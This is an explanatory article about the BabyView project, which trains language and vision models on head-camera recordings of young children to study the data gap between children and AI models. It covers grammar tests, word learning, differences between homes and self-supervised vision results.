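# Michael C. Frank's BabyView project: training AI models on what young children see and hear

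## The data gap and the BabyView recordings

BabyView is a growing collection of video and sound from cameras that young children wear on their heads, mostly at home. Michael C. Frank, a Stanford psychologist who studies how children learn language, built it with Bria Long, Daniel Yamins and others. They use it to describe children's everyday experience and to train AI models.

The BabyView project grew out of what Frank calls the "data gap", the difference between how much data a child needs to reach a competence and how much a model needs. A child learns to talk from some tens of millions of words, while the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from trillions.

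### The argument for a data gap

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, made the case in a short article for cognitive scientists. Laid out step by step, with the round numbers that researchers now use, it runs like this:

1. Children become competent on roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ words (ten million to a hundred million).
2. Large language models train on about 10¹² to 10¹³ words.
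3. Children and models reach comparable competence, so the comparison is fair.
4. Something other than the quantity of language must therefore explain why children are so efficient.

The figure for children is extrapolated from samples, because nobody has counted every word a child hears. Frank took a million words a month as a soft upper bound, which gives 60 million by age five. For children who hear little speech, the estimate drops to about 100,000 words a month, or six million by age five. Reading later adds perhaps ten million words a year, and even a literate 20-year-old probably stays near 400 million. Other estimates are higher. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on training small models to tell stories, puts a child's total at between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. The higher estimates hardly matter because the data gap spans four to six orders of magnitude (factors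 of ten) on the round numbers above, and raising the child's figure tenfold removes only one of them.

The figure for models is more certain. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 10¹². *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) gives 10¹² to 10¹³ words for many current models. These figures measure how much data developers chose to use, not the minimum a model would need to do what a five-year-old does. Developers had little reason to use less, since more data kept producing better models. Large models also learn computer code, many languages and a great deal of encyclopedic fact from that text, and no child learns these things.

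Measuring the gap properly requires training models on child-scale data, meaning data comparable in amount and kind to what one child experiences. In 2023 Frank thought such models managed incoherent autocompletion at best and could not pick up a new task from a prompt. Results since then have been more mixed. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports acceptable progress on grammar from BabyView transcripts, but weaker results on meaning. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, November 2026) describes a network that learned from recordings of infants' homes and gained vocabulary at a pace similar to that of real children.

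The claim of comparable competence is probably the weakest part of the argument, and Frank raised the objection himself. Developers test models on complex reasoning, while psychologists give children simple tasks with a lot of support. A model may also pass a test because the answers were in its training text. Even when models and children score equally, their abilities can differ. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an attempt to impose something like a child's limits on GPT-2, a small older language model, which still didn't produce childlike language.

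Frank replied that the gap would remain under fairer tests, because human adults pass most of the evaluations that developers set for language models despite having heard or read far less language. This argument is weaker now, because the best current models do some things that very few adults can do, and a learner that acquires more abilities might reasonably need more data. It still seems right for modest abilities, such as matching a word to a picture, where the same test can be given to a child and a small model.

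Even if all of this is right, it only rules out the number of words as the full explanation. Children may still get more data of some other kind, since a child who hears sixty million words has also spent five years looking at and handling things. Feng and Frank point out that two learners who hear the same number of words can still encounter very different vocabulary, topics and sentence structures, and these differences may matter a lot when data are scarce.

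### Candidate explanations

In 2023, Frank offered three explanations for the data gap, which can all be true together. He added that part of the apparent gap may come from testing children and models unequally.

One is prior structure. Evolution may have equipped infants with some knowledge of objects, agents and events before they take in any data, or with a brain whose wiring lets them acquire that knowledge quickly. Machine learning researchers call these inductive biases, the factors that lead a learner to favor some solutions over others when many fit the data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats the models' need for so much data as direct evidence that they lack human-like biases. But saying that children have better biases only restates the gap until somebody names a bias, builds it into a model and shows that the model then needs less data. *A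 Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The "poverty of the stimulus" is the old claim in linguistics that children master some rules for which their input gives too little evidence. Building several biases into language models improved their general grammar fairly reliably, but the benefit on those rules seemed to depend on the details of the model and the set-up.

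Another explanation is that children can connect the words they hear with what they see, touch, taste and smell. A child can link "cup" to an actual cup, whereas a text-only model has to work out what cups are from the words that appear around "cup". How much this helps depends on how often people talk about what is in front of the child, which nobody can determine without seeing what is there.

Children also learn actively and socially. Much of what they hear comes in exchanges they take part in, often in simplified language. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics has built a theoretical framework around this idea. According to Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*, she and her colleagues stress that children create their own opportunities to learn by crawling, pointing and vocalizing. The institute's announcement, *Brains over Bots*,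 estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

Frank supported the social explanation by noting that chatbots became good at conversation after developers trained them with human feedback. This is rather weak evidence, because developers had already trained the models on enormous quantities of text. The feedback shows that interaction can shape a model's behavior, but it is little evidence that interaction reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Interaction may also help children in a way that has no counterpart in a model. A language model processes every sentence it gets, so it doesn't need the boost in attention that a toddler gets when somebody is talking to them.

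Unlike the other candid
ate explanations, unequal tests would shrink the gap instead of explaining it. Frank has since added another possibility. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compared vocabulary growth in 1,841 children with that of language models and found that children learn more from each further stretch of experience than from the one before. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. The models showed no such acceleration, even when they trained on speech to children. Acceleration may well account for much of children's efficiency, though it needs explaining too. Frank suggests that memory and processing speed mature, and that children use the language they already have to learn more. The first is part of a learner's built-in endowment,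 but a better model might imitate the second.

### Why new recordings

These explanations make different predictions about what a model could learn from a child's experience, but in 2023 there was little recorded experience to train on. Frank considered CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed talk with children, too small to train a large language model. Collections that included pictures were even smaller.

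The best available video was SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The video is egocentric, meaning it was recorded from the wearer's viewpoint. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *SAYCam*, used a small camcorder on a headband, with a fisheye lens to widen its view. The families lived in the United States and Australia, and each child had a psychologist as primary caregiver, as Vong and Lake (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. Researchers learned a surprising amount from SAYCam, but three psychologists' children are weak evidence for claims about children in general, and the low resolution limits what a vision model can learn.

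In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Xiang and colleagues (2024) set out to do better on both counts. They mounted a GoPro on a soft child-safety helmet and turned it to record a tall picture, which can show both the toy in a child's hands and the face of the adult above. For *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) filmed infants at home with an earlier hat camera that covered only 41 degrees from top to bottom. The GoPro's accelerometer and gyroscope also record how the head moves.

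| | SAYCam | BabyView, release 2025.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 3 | 31 |
| Hours of video | about 476 | 868 |
| Image size | 480 by 640 pixels | at least 720 by 1,280 pixels |
| Field of view | 109° across, 70° top to bottom | 75° across, 100° top to bottom |
| Recording times | about two hours a week, ideally one at a fixed time and one at random | whenever parents chose, ideally 45 minutes a week or more |

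Head cameras do not record where the eyes point. Clerkin and Smith explain that eye-tracking equipment would be unsafe on infants at home with no experimenter present. Researchers instead rely on the finding that freely moving infants mostly look toward the middle of whatever their head is facing. A model trained on such video therefore gets the whole scene, with nothing marking which part held the child's attention.

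### From 493 hours to 2,701

The collection has grown quickly. The 2024 preprint described 493 hours of recordings, including some from a preschool, of children from six months to five years old. Release 2025.1 brought the home recordings to 868 hours, the total given in the 2025 version of the paper. Other counts of that release differ slightly. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), who built a public modeling challenge on it, report 863 hours in *EgoBabyVLM*, and the project's website lists 894. Release 2025.2 reached 1,428 hours, according to the project's *Dataset* page. By October 2026, Frank, Tan and colleagues were working with release 2026.1, which holds 2,701 hours from 51 children (*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, 2026).

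The team is aiming for 4,000 hours of recordings, which is about one year of a child's waking life at eleven hours a day, and expects to continue recording through the 2026–27 academic year. Those hours will be combined from different children. In the mainly English part of release 2026.1, each child contributed between 12 minutes and 192 hours, and the maximum is equivalent to about two and a half weeks of waking life.

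After filtering, Feng and Frank extracted about 4.67 million English words from release 2026.1, fewer than the hours of recordings might suggest. By Frank's 2023 estimates, that is nearly five months of input for a child in a very talkative home, or nearly four years for a child who hears little. So a language model trained on all of BabyView has received less language than most children with a comparable vocabulary, which may partly explain its shortcomings.

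Other groups have recorded much more of each child's daily life. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings from 15 American homes with 17 infants, made for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. The roughly 1.18 million hours of raw recordings include stretches of ordinary life that a weekly session misses. BabyView has far fewer hours, but it covers more households and records from the child's point of view.

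### Transcripts, questionnaires and consent

Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. For the 2025 paper, Long and colleagues checked its output against careful human transcripts and found an overall word error rate of 0.35, or roughly one error for every three words spoken. The rate is the number of words the software got wrong, missed or invented, divided by the number actually spoken. Because invented words count as errors, the rate can exceed one, and for the speech of the youngest camera-wearers it was 1.08. The software transcribes adults' speech, which makes up most of what a child learns from, much more accurately. Still, every language model trained on BabyView learns from a somewhat garbled record of what the child heard. The errors seem to do limited damage to how well models learn grammar, since small models trained on these transcripts did about as well as models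 trained on equal amounts of hand-transcribed speech.

Every three months, parents in English-speaking families also fill in the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, a vocabulary checklist on which they mark the words their child understands or says. By release 2025.2, the project had collected 102 of these forms, six of them in Spanish. With the forms, researchers can connect what a particular child saw and heard with what that child went on to learn, which they couldn't do from video alone.

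Footage from inside a family's home is among the most sensitive kinds of research data. Parents give consent in a one-to-one conversation, and they can mark a video for deletion while recording or withdraw any part of it during the following six months. The team then distributes the recordings through Databrary, an archive for developmental video funded by the US National Institutes of Health. To access them, researchers need authorization through their institution, under an agreement that forbids them to identify participants or share the videos. Because only authorized researchers can access the footage, in practice it stays out of general web scrapes.

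### Who is in the recordings, and when

The 31 families in the 2025 paper are not typical. In 24 of them at least one parent has a graduate degree, and in all but one a parent has a four-year college degree. The 27 families that reported their income averaged about $232,000 a year. Twenty-two families live in California, and only two live outside the United States, one in Canada and one in South Korea. None of the children is Black. But 14 of the 31 children hear more than one language at home, and the team says the sample is more diverse in race, ethnicity and income than earlier collections of this kind.

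Parents also decide when to switch the camera on. They leave out bath time, and for privacy they record mostly indoors. Frank and colleagues suspect that parents tend to record when there is more talk than usual, so the average of 697 utterances an hour in their data is likely an upper bound on the hourly average over a child's whole day.

These biases affect language and vision models differently. If recorded hours are unusually talkative, a model gets more language per hour than a child does, so its failures are harder to attribute to a lack of input. But children also see streets, shops and playgrounds that hardly appear in the footage, and a vision model trained on footage of living rooms may do worse because it has seen less variety. Comparisons between a model and a child on the same number of hours are therefore approximate, especially for vision.

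### What a recording can test

The recordings are well suited to studying seeing and hearing because researchers can train one model on the transcripts, another on the images and a third on both, then compare what each has learned. Most of this work uses self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on raw data without human labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of it. This suits the comparison with children because infants don't learn from labeled sets of photographs.

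Researchers can also test the role of prior structure by training different models on the same recordings. If a model with some built-in notion of objects learned much more from the same 868 hours than a model without one, that would be good evidence that structure can substitute for data, though it would not show that infants have that particular structure.

The recordings do less than the questionnaires to solve the problem of unequal tests for children and models. The questionnaires at least provide a list of words for testing both. Other comparisons lack data on children. Long and colleagues note that toddlers could not sort all the categories in ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs for testing vision models, and that data on how young children judge grammatical sentences are lacking, so nobody knows what score a model should reach.

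A model can in principle learn from some of the social cues in the footage, such as parents pointing, holding things up and responding to the child. But the parents are adjusting to the child rather than to the model. When a mother repeats a word because her son looked puzzled, the repetition comes at the right moment for him, but the model may have already learned the word or may have failed to process the previous several minutes correctly.

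The same difficulty is worse for active learning. Suppose a girl turns toward a noise, picks up a toy and holds it out, and her father names it. A model trained on the recording benefits in a way from her curiosity, but she chose the toy because it interested her, given what she knew at the time. The model cannot turn the toy over to see the side that would have resolved its own uncertainty, or find out what would have happened if she had dropped it.

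This limits what a model's success or failure can show. If a model that only watches fails, the reason might be that it couldn't act, or any of the other reasons above. If it succeeds, that would show that a learner can learn without acting for itself, though only from footage that an active child had already selected.

Testing active learning directly requires a learner that can act. Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology built one in simulation, and Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, reports that their virtual robot learned language twice as fast when given curiosity. BabyView comes closest to this with its motion data, although a model trained on the data would not choose the movements itself. Long and colleagues suspect that models would learn more efficiently if they knew how the child's head was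 moving, which would help them tell a moving object from a moving camera.

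## Learning language from what children hear

To find out what a child's language input can teach, researchers train the same small language model from scratch on different sets of transcripts and compare the test scores. Since the model stays the same, any reliable difference in the scores should come from the transcripts. By contrast, entrants in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, look for better ways to train models on a limited amount of text.

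Most of the BabyView studies use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design with roughly a hundred million parameters. It learns by predicting each word from the words before it. The researchers keep the child's speech in the transcripts, with each speaker labeled, because the adults' half of a conversation makes little sense alone.

The model typically trains on the same transcripts up to 20 times, while a child hears each sentence once. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, call this an important and often overlooked limitation of such studies. The BabyLM organizers have argued that people can also revisit their memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as equivalent to repeated training. The word counts below therefore make the models look somewhat more efficient than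 they are.

### The Zorro test

The main test of grammar is Zorro, which Philip Huebner and colleagues published in 2021. It consists of pairs of sentences made from simple words, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. One of its sentences is "the lie on the foot is flat", and a suitable partner would be "the lie on the foot are flat". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Guessing would get about 50% of the pairs right. The pairs come from 23 templates covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

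Zorro is a fairly weak test. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) got 94% of it right using simple rules that ignore sentence structure, such as choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". They also trained a 5-gram model on speech from the CHILDES archive. This model, which only counts how often each word follows the four words before it, scored 63.4%.

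A high score on Zorro is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned grammar, and even a modest score can be misleading. When Feng and Frank trained GPT-2 small on 25,000 words of BabyView, less than a day's speech in a very talkative home, its score rose from 48.4% before any training to 59.4%. Its accuracy rose by 33.5 percentage points on the case of pronouns ("he" or "him") but by only 0.1 on subject-verb agreement.

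### How grammar improves with more words

For the 2025 dataset paper, Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 separately on 1.7 million words from each of three sources. The model scored 63.5% when trained on BabyView, 63.3% on SAYCam and 63.7% on CHILDES, which people transcribed by hand. Scores varied by one or two points across repeated training runs, so these three are effectively equal. Training on 24.5 million words of CHILDES raised the score to 78.3%.

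That is a gain of about 3.8 points for each doubling of the data. If that rate continued, a model trained on 60 million words, Frank's upper estimate of what a five-year-old has heard, would score about 83%. Without comparable scores from children, nobody knows whether this would match a child's score.

Adults provide a rough substitute. On BLiMP, a harder test of the same kind, individual adults score close to 90%. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 reached 75% after training on 100 million words, while the best model in their review reached 86%. They accept adults as a fair standard because several studies suggest that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. By this measure the best small models are fairly close on average, but there are some failures. For example, GPT-2 stayed near chance at every size they reviewed on pairs that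 test how English forms questions. Bazin and colleagues also found that models do much of their learning in the first ten million words, so the 83% may be optimistic.

### Is speech to children better training data?

One explanation for children's efficiency is that they get better data. Adults speak more simply to toddlers, and conversations become more complex as the child grows. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this explanation in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* by training GPT-2 on equal amounts of text from five sources.

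The researchers created one of the sources, TinyDialogues, by having GPT-4 write conversations that each center on a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. For each conversation, they specified the type, the other speakers and three words that children of that age know. In one, a babysitter explains to a two-year-old where the water in the pool has gone.

| Training text (24.5 million words each) | GPT-2's score on Zorro |
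|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% |
| BabyLM's mixture of speech, stories and Wikipedia | 82.9% |

Language models learned no better from speech to children than from an encyclopedia. Presenting the speech in the order a child would hear it didn't help either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% when the conversations were ordered from the youngest children to the oldest, and 77.6% when that order was reversed. Feng and colleagues concluded that children's efficiency probably comes more from how they learn than from the data. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after comparisons that included French and German.

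This is good evidence against the idea that speech to children is simply richer text, but it is weaker evidence about children. The value of a text depends on the learner. GPT-2 did equally well with CHILDES and TinyDialogues, but RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, scored 58.4% after training on CHILDES and 78.5% after training on TinyDialogues. Bazin and colleagues also point out that children may respond to something in the speech that a language model cannot detect, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

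Scores on Zorro can also hide differences between sources. Feng and Frank trained GPT-2 small on BabyView and on TinyDialogues written for two-year-olds, at sizes from 800,000 to 3.2 million words. The models trained on BabyView scored about 4.5 points higher. Much of that lead came from a single phenomenon, the restrictions on where words like "ever" can appear. They led by 32 points on it, which Feng and Frank could not fully explain. TinyDialogues was often better for learning which words have similar meanings.

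### Meaning and vocabulary

Models trained on BabyView do worse on meaning than on grammar. For *Baby Scale*, Feng, Alvin Tan and Frank trained a separate model on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families and another on all the transcripts together. GPT-2 small averaged 55% on Zorro when trained on one family's transcripts and scored 67% when trained on all of them.

Scores on two other tests stayed close to 50%. One measures whether a model applies a category's properties to its members, for example by inferring that a "wug" has feathers if a wug is a bird. The other measures whether a model can tell plausible events from implausible ones. The model trained on data from all the families scored 50.5% on the first and 50.1% on the second.

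Both tests are learnable, since scores rose when the researchers trained models on 10 to 200 million words of TinyDialogues. But those models had many more words and more varied conversations than BabyView provides, so it is unclear whether BabyView lacks quantity or variety. The researchers suspect that talk at home is not enough to learn about the wider world, and that books and outings matter.

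They also asked whether the same words are hard for the models and for children. They used the parents' vocabulary checklists to estimate the age at which half of children say each word, then compared that age with the probability the models gave the word in context. The paper's abstract reports a correlation, but the models' probabilities never predicted those ages better than word frequency did, which can be calculated without a model.

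Feng and Frank's later attempts had the same problem. The order in which their models learned words added nothing useful to a prediction that already used frequency, concreteness and word class. Models trained on a particular child's transcripts were slightly better at predicting which words that child could say, but again frequency alone did better. So far, researchers have learned little from these models about how children learn words, beyond the fact that common words tend to come earlier.

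### Each home has its own vocabulary

In their October 2026 study, Feng and Frank looked more closely at differences between homes. They took samples of exactly 100,000 words from 16 children and trained 144 small GPT-2 models, nine per child. They then measured how well each model predicted new speech from every child's home.

Their measure is bits per word. A model scores one bit if it gives the next word a probability of one half and two bits if it gives a probability of one quarter, so lower is better. On average, the models scored 0.77 bits per word lower on their own child's home than on the others, and the advantage held for all 16 children. This means the models gave the words spoken in their own child's home about 1.7 times the probability they gave the words spoken in other homes.

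About 95% of the advantage came from words that were missing from the model's training sample, though these made up only 6% of the words in the test. GPT-2 has to spell out an unfamiliar word from fragments, which takes many bits, and other homes presumably contain more words that are hard for it to spell. These include names, household terms and words for rare objects, along with some transcription errors. The other 94% of words contributed only about 0.04 bits, so for familiar words it hardly mattered whose home the model had learned from.

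A 5-gram model, which counts short runs of words, produced much the same pattern as GPT-2 of which homes resemble which. The correlation between the two patterns was .91, leaving out each model's score on its own child. Short runs of words are therefore enough to explain most of the differences between homes, and we don't need to suppose that each family has its own grammar.

The differences last, however. In a related experiment, models still had an advantage of about 0.46 bits on other people's speech in the same home 6 to 12 months later.

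Feng and Frank also varied the number of children who contributed to a sample of 100,000 words, and tested the models on speech pooled from all the children. The number of bits per word fell by 0.124 for each unit of ln *k*, where *k* is the number of children and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 10 is about 2.30, going from one child to ten lowers it by about 0.29, and going from ten to 18 lowers it by only another 0.07.

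Training on more children clearly helps a model predict the mixture, but mostly because the training text then looks more like the test text. The similarity in word frequencies between the two explained 93% of the variation in performance, while the number of children explained 67%. The researchers did not test the models on a child whose home was absent from the data. Adding children did not clearly improve grammar. Going from one child to ten raised the Zorro score by an estimated half a point or so, well within the noise. With 250,000 words there were hints of a benefit, but they depended on how the researchers scored the test.

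### Do some families provide better data?

Developmental psychologists have long argued that both the quality and the quantity of speech to children matter. *Baby Scale* suggested the same is true for models. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points, and the researchers looked for explanations in 175 features of the transcripts, including the variety of word sequences and the number of questions.

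The evidence for this was weak. The families' transcripts ranged from about 1,200 to 726,000 tokens, and several of the best predictors were measures of size, such as the number of words the child spoke. Retraining GPT-2 small on the same family's transcripts, changing only the random starting point, typically moved its score by two or three points, about as much as many of the differences between families. With 175 features and only 25 sets of training data, some features will also fit by chance. When the researchers predicted scores for data they had held back, the better of their two methods explained 66% of the variation on Zorro for one of the four models and 29% for another, but did worse than guessing the average for the other two.

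The October study was a better test because every child contributed the same number of words, and the researchers drew three samples from each. The variance in grammar scores between children was only 13% of the variance from drawing a new sample or retraining the model. So most of the apparent differences in quality between the children's data probably came from differences in quantity and from noise.

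This doesn't show that all homes are equally good for learning grammar. Models trained on 100,000 words score only a little above chance, so their scores can't differ much between homes. With that little data, GPT-2 is still worse at predicting BabyView speech than a 5-gram model, which it overtakes somewhere between 400,000 and 1.6 million words, depending on how it is trained. A real difference between homes might appear only with more data than most of the families have recorded.

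### The sampling objection

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, which describes Princeton's day-long recordings of 15 homes, raises a more basic objection. It lists BabyView among the datasets that capture only "thin slices" of a child's life, and argues that combining slices from many children produces an average household that doesn't match any real one.

The Princeton researchers compared word frequencies across nine collections of speech, CHILDES and eight of the homes in their study. They counted a word as matching between two collections if its frequencies in them were within a factor of two. By this generous standard, about 52% of words matched in at most four of the nine collections, and only 23% matched in seven or more. Nouns varied between homes more than verbs did. When the researchers sampled days at random from each home, the sample came to resemble that home's full record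 slowly, and at a similar rate across homes.

Feng and Frank's results support the first half of this argument. If 95% of a model's advantage in its own home comes from words missing from its training sample, then homes differ in their less common words. Pooling doesn't solve the problem, because Feng and Frank measured its benefit on pooled speech, which again represents the average household.

If a family says a word ten times in nearly three years, a tenth of the recordings will contain it about once on average, and often not at all, so they give a poor estimate of its frequency. Any sample has this problem with rare words, and the Princeton researchers say that studies of the most frequent words need less recording. Small samples can also capture something distinctive about a home, since models trained on BabyView's could still recognize a child's household months later.

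How much the objection matters therefore depends on the research question. Word order and agreement appear in almost every conversation, and grammar scores hardly changed with the choice of child. At 1.7 million words, they also hardly changed between BabyView, SAYCam and CHILDES. Sparse recording seems good enough for studying how grammar improves with data, at least as measured by Zorro.

The objection is serious for vocabulary. The Princeton team has between about 1,500 and 6,200 hours of speech near the infant from each of those eight homes, while the most-recorded child in the mainly English part of BabyView has 192 hours of video. If a parent ticks "zebra" on the checklist and the word never appears in the transcripts, the most likely explanation is that the child heard it when the camera was off.

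## Learning to see from children's video

Like home conversation, home video is repetitive, and its rare items are hard to count. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects*, took one frame per second from the 868 hours of release 2025.1 and used detection software to look for things named on the vocabulary checklist. Chairs and toys appeared constantly, while penguins and vitamins hardly appeared at all. On 100 frames that the researchers labeled by hand, 71% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 81% of the objects present. The counts for rare objects are unreliable because a few false detections could outnumber the correct ones. But hand-labeled footage of infants' mealtimes had already shown the same uneven pattern.

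The objects also look different from those in photographs. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) found that children see objects at unusual angles, partly hidden and surrounded by clutter. Many categories, especially animals, appear mostly as depictions. The same team compared BabyView's objects with a curated collection of photographs, according to an abstract in *Object Recognition* (2026), a program of conference talks from the Vision Sciences Society. The match was good for zebras (a correlation of 0.75) and poor for slippers (0.15). That may be because picture books show zebras much as photographs do, while slippers are often partly hidden.

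Children also keep seeing the same few things. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that, for eight common categories at mealtimes, an infant's three most frequent examples made up 78% of all views of the category. So a child gets many views of one cup, whereas vision models usually learn from collections that show many cups once each. The paper presents this repetition as helpful to infants, but engineers designed their models for a different kind of data.

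### A standard vision model on home video

Long and colleagues tested how well a current method learns from this video. They trained DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta, from scratch on still frames. The model learns by producing similar internal descriptions for different views of the same picture. The researchers then froze the model, so that it could learn nothing more, and used labeled ImageNet photographs to train a readout, which turns the model's internal states into an answer. The readout was linear, meaning it only adds up weighted features, so correct answers are mostly due to the frozen model.

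| DINOv2's training images | ImageNet accuracy | Depth error (lower is better) | Labeling regions of a scene (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% | 0.526 | 22.0 |
| SAYCam | 52.5% | 0.518 | 21.1 |
| SAYCam and 430 hours of BabyView | 53.3% | 0.511 | 22.5 |
| SAYCam and 868 hours of BabyView | 53.3% | 0.505 | 22.8 |
| Ego4D (video from adults' head cameras) | 54.4% | 0.525 | 23.8 |
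| ImageNet | 77.6% | 0.456 | 34.7 |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%, so the model learned a lot from the home video. The researchers had expected BabyView's sharper pictures and larger number of homes to help, but on ImageNet they didn't. Doubling the hours of BabyView video added nothing to the linear readout's score and one point to the score of another readout, which labels a photograph by finding similar labeled ones. The learning method mattered much more. An older method, MoCo v3, reached only 27.3% when trained on 430 hours of BabyView.

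The shortfall is smaller for depth. Measured from an untrained model's depth error of 0.886, training on home video achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement that training on ImageNet did, compared with about two-thirds for the other two tasks. The shortfall may be smaller partly because the depth readout is a larger trained network that can do more of the task itself.

### The estimate of ten million hours

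Long and colleagues also trained DINOv2 on fractions of the footage, from 1% upward, and fitted a log-linear trend to the results, where each tenfold increase in hours adds the same number of points. On this trend, the model would need more than 10 million hours of video to match either people or a model trained on ImageNet. At 4,000 waking hours a year, that is about 2,500 years.

A small change in the trend would change this number a lot. The researchers fitted the trend to data spanning only about two tenfold increases, up to about 1,300 hours in the largest run, and it has to continue through almost four more. Going from 53.3% to 77.6% over that range requires a gain of about six points per tenfold increase. If the true gain were seven points, four million hours would be enough, but at five points the model would need about 100 million. Emin Orhan, who used different training methods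 and video, had earlier made some estimates that were higher and some that were lower.

Five years of waking life is about 20,000 hours, little more than ten times the existing data. At six points per tenfold increase, that would bring DINOv2 to about 60%. So even if the figure of ten million is badly wrong, more footage of the same kind probably won't bring this method to ImageNet accuracy within a childhood. Language models improved much faster with more transcribed speech, though the largest set of transcripts came from CHILDES, not BabyView. Long and colleagues suspect this is because transcripts resemble ordinary training text and are already divided into words, while frames from a child's camera look very different from curated photographs.

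### Is ImageNet a fair test?

Toddlers would fail this test too, since ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds and children's ability to recognize objects keeps improving through middle childhood. The readout is also trained on more than a million labeled photographs. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage because the test photographs come from the same collection.

The child's viewpoint isn't the main problem, since Ego4D, with 3,670 hours of video from 931 adults wearing cameras, raised accuracy by only a point or two. DINOv2 seems to depend on people choosing varied pictures with a clear subject. Children learn to see without anyone selecting their pictures, so there is still a gap between them and the model, but we can infer little from it about how far the model falls short of a two-year-old.

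Long and colleagues suggest comparing models and children on motion, depth and three-dimensional shape instead, because children may master these long before they can make fine distinctions between categories.

### Predicting the next frame

Aw, Kotar and colleagues, including Frank and Yamins, built a model for tasks of this kind in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026). "Zero-shot" means that the model does a task without any training or labeled examples for it.

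The model trains on pairs of frames from the same video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, each divided into 1,024 patches. It gets all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second frame's patches, and predicts the rest. Training minimizes the average of ‖*f*₂ − *f̂*₂‖², the squared difference between the pixels of the real second frame, *f*₂, and the predicted one, *f̂*₂.

The visible patches are too sparse to show what things look like, so the model has to get appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out what moved. A few patches therefore come to control the motion in the predicted frame. In a check on other videos, revealing 1% of the second frame removed 65% of the prediction error in the rest of that frame.

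The researchers use this to get information from the trained model. They change a small part of the input, run the model with and without the change, and compare the predictions. To measure motion, they paint a white dot on a point in the first frame and find where the two predictions differ most, which is where that point has moved. To compare depths, they do the same with pictures from a left and a right camera, since nearer points shift more between the two.

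Finding an object's boundaries takes more steps. Suppose the picture shows a mug on a table.

1. Use the picture as the first frame and hide almost all of the second.
2. Copy a patch of the mug into the second frame, 25 to 35 pixels from its original position. Leave the corners of the picture visible and unchanged, which signals that the camera is still.
3. Let the model predict the rest. Parts of an object moved together in the training videos, so it predicts that the whole mug has moved and the table has not.
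4. Use the white-dot method to measure how far each point moved between the original picture and the predicted one.
5. Keep the points that moved more than a set distance. Repeat this for eight directions and combine the results.

The points that remain are the mug. Nobody has given the model an outline of an object at any stage.

### How well it works

The table gives results for the larger version of the model, which has a billion parameters. The supervised systems learned from examples with the correct answers attached.

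| Test | Trained on 868 hours of BabyView | Trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video | Supervised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points located correctly | 65.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% (DPFlow) |
| Depth: farther of two points chosen | 89.3% | 96.1% | 88.3% (MiDaS-CNN, one picture), 100% (FoundationStereo, two pictures) |
| Boundaries: overlap with the correct outline | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 (Mask2Former), 0.62 (SAM2) |

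These are strong results for a model that learned only from children's video, though some comparisons favor it. CoTracker3, a supervised system for following points through a video, scored 58.0% when given only two frames but 74.5% with the whole video. On computer-generated scenes, the supervised systems were slightly better at motion. The main depth test has only 103 pairs of points, so the lead over MiDaS-CNN amounts to about one pair, and MiDaS-CNN had to judge depth from a single picture. None of the comparisons is with children. Aw and colleagues used supervised systems as a stand-in because few tests suit both models and people.

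The model did about as well on most tasks when it was trained on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. This was true even when it was trained on the video only once, in order of the child's age. The recordings amount to only twelve days of waking life, although they contain more variety than twelve consecutive days would because they span 21 months. Video from one home seems to be enough for learning these abilities, though not for learning vocabulary.

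### Training or readout?

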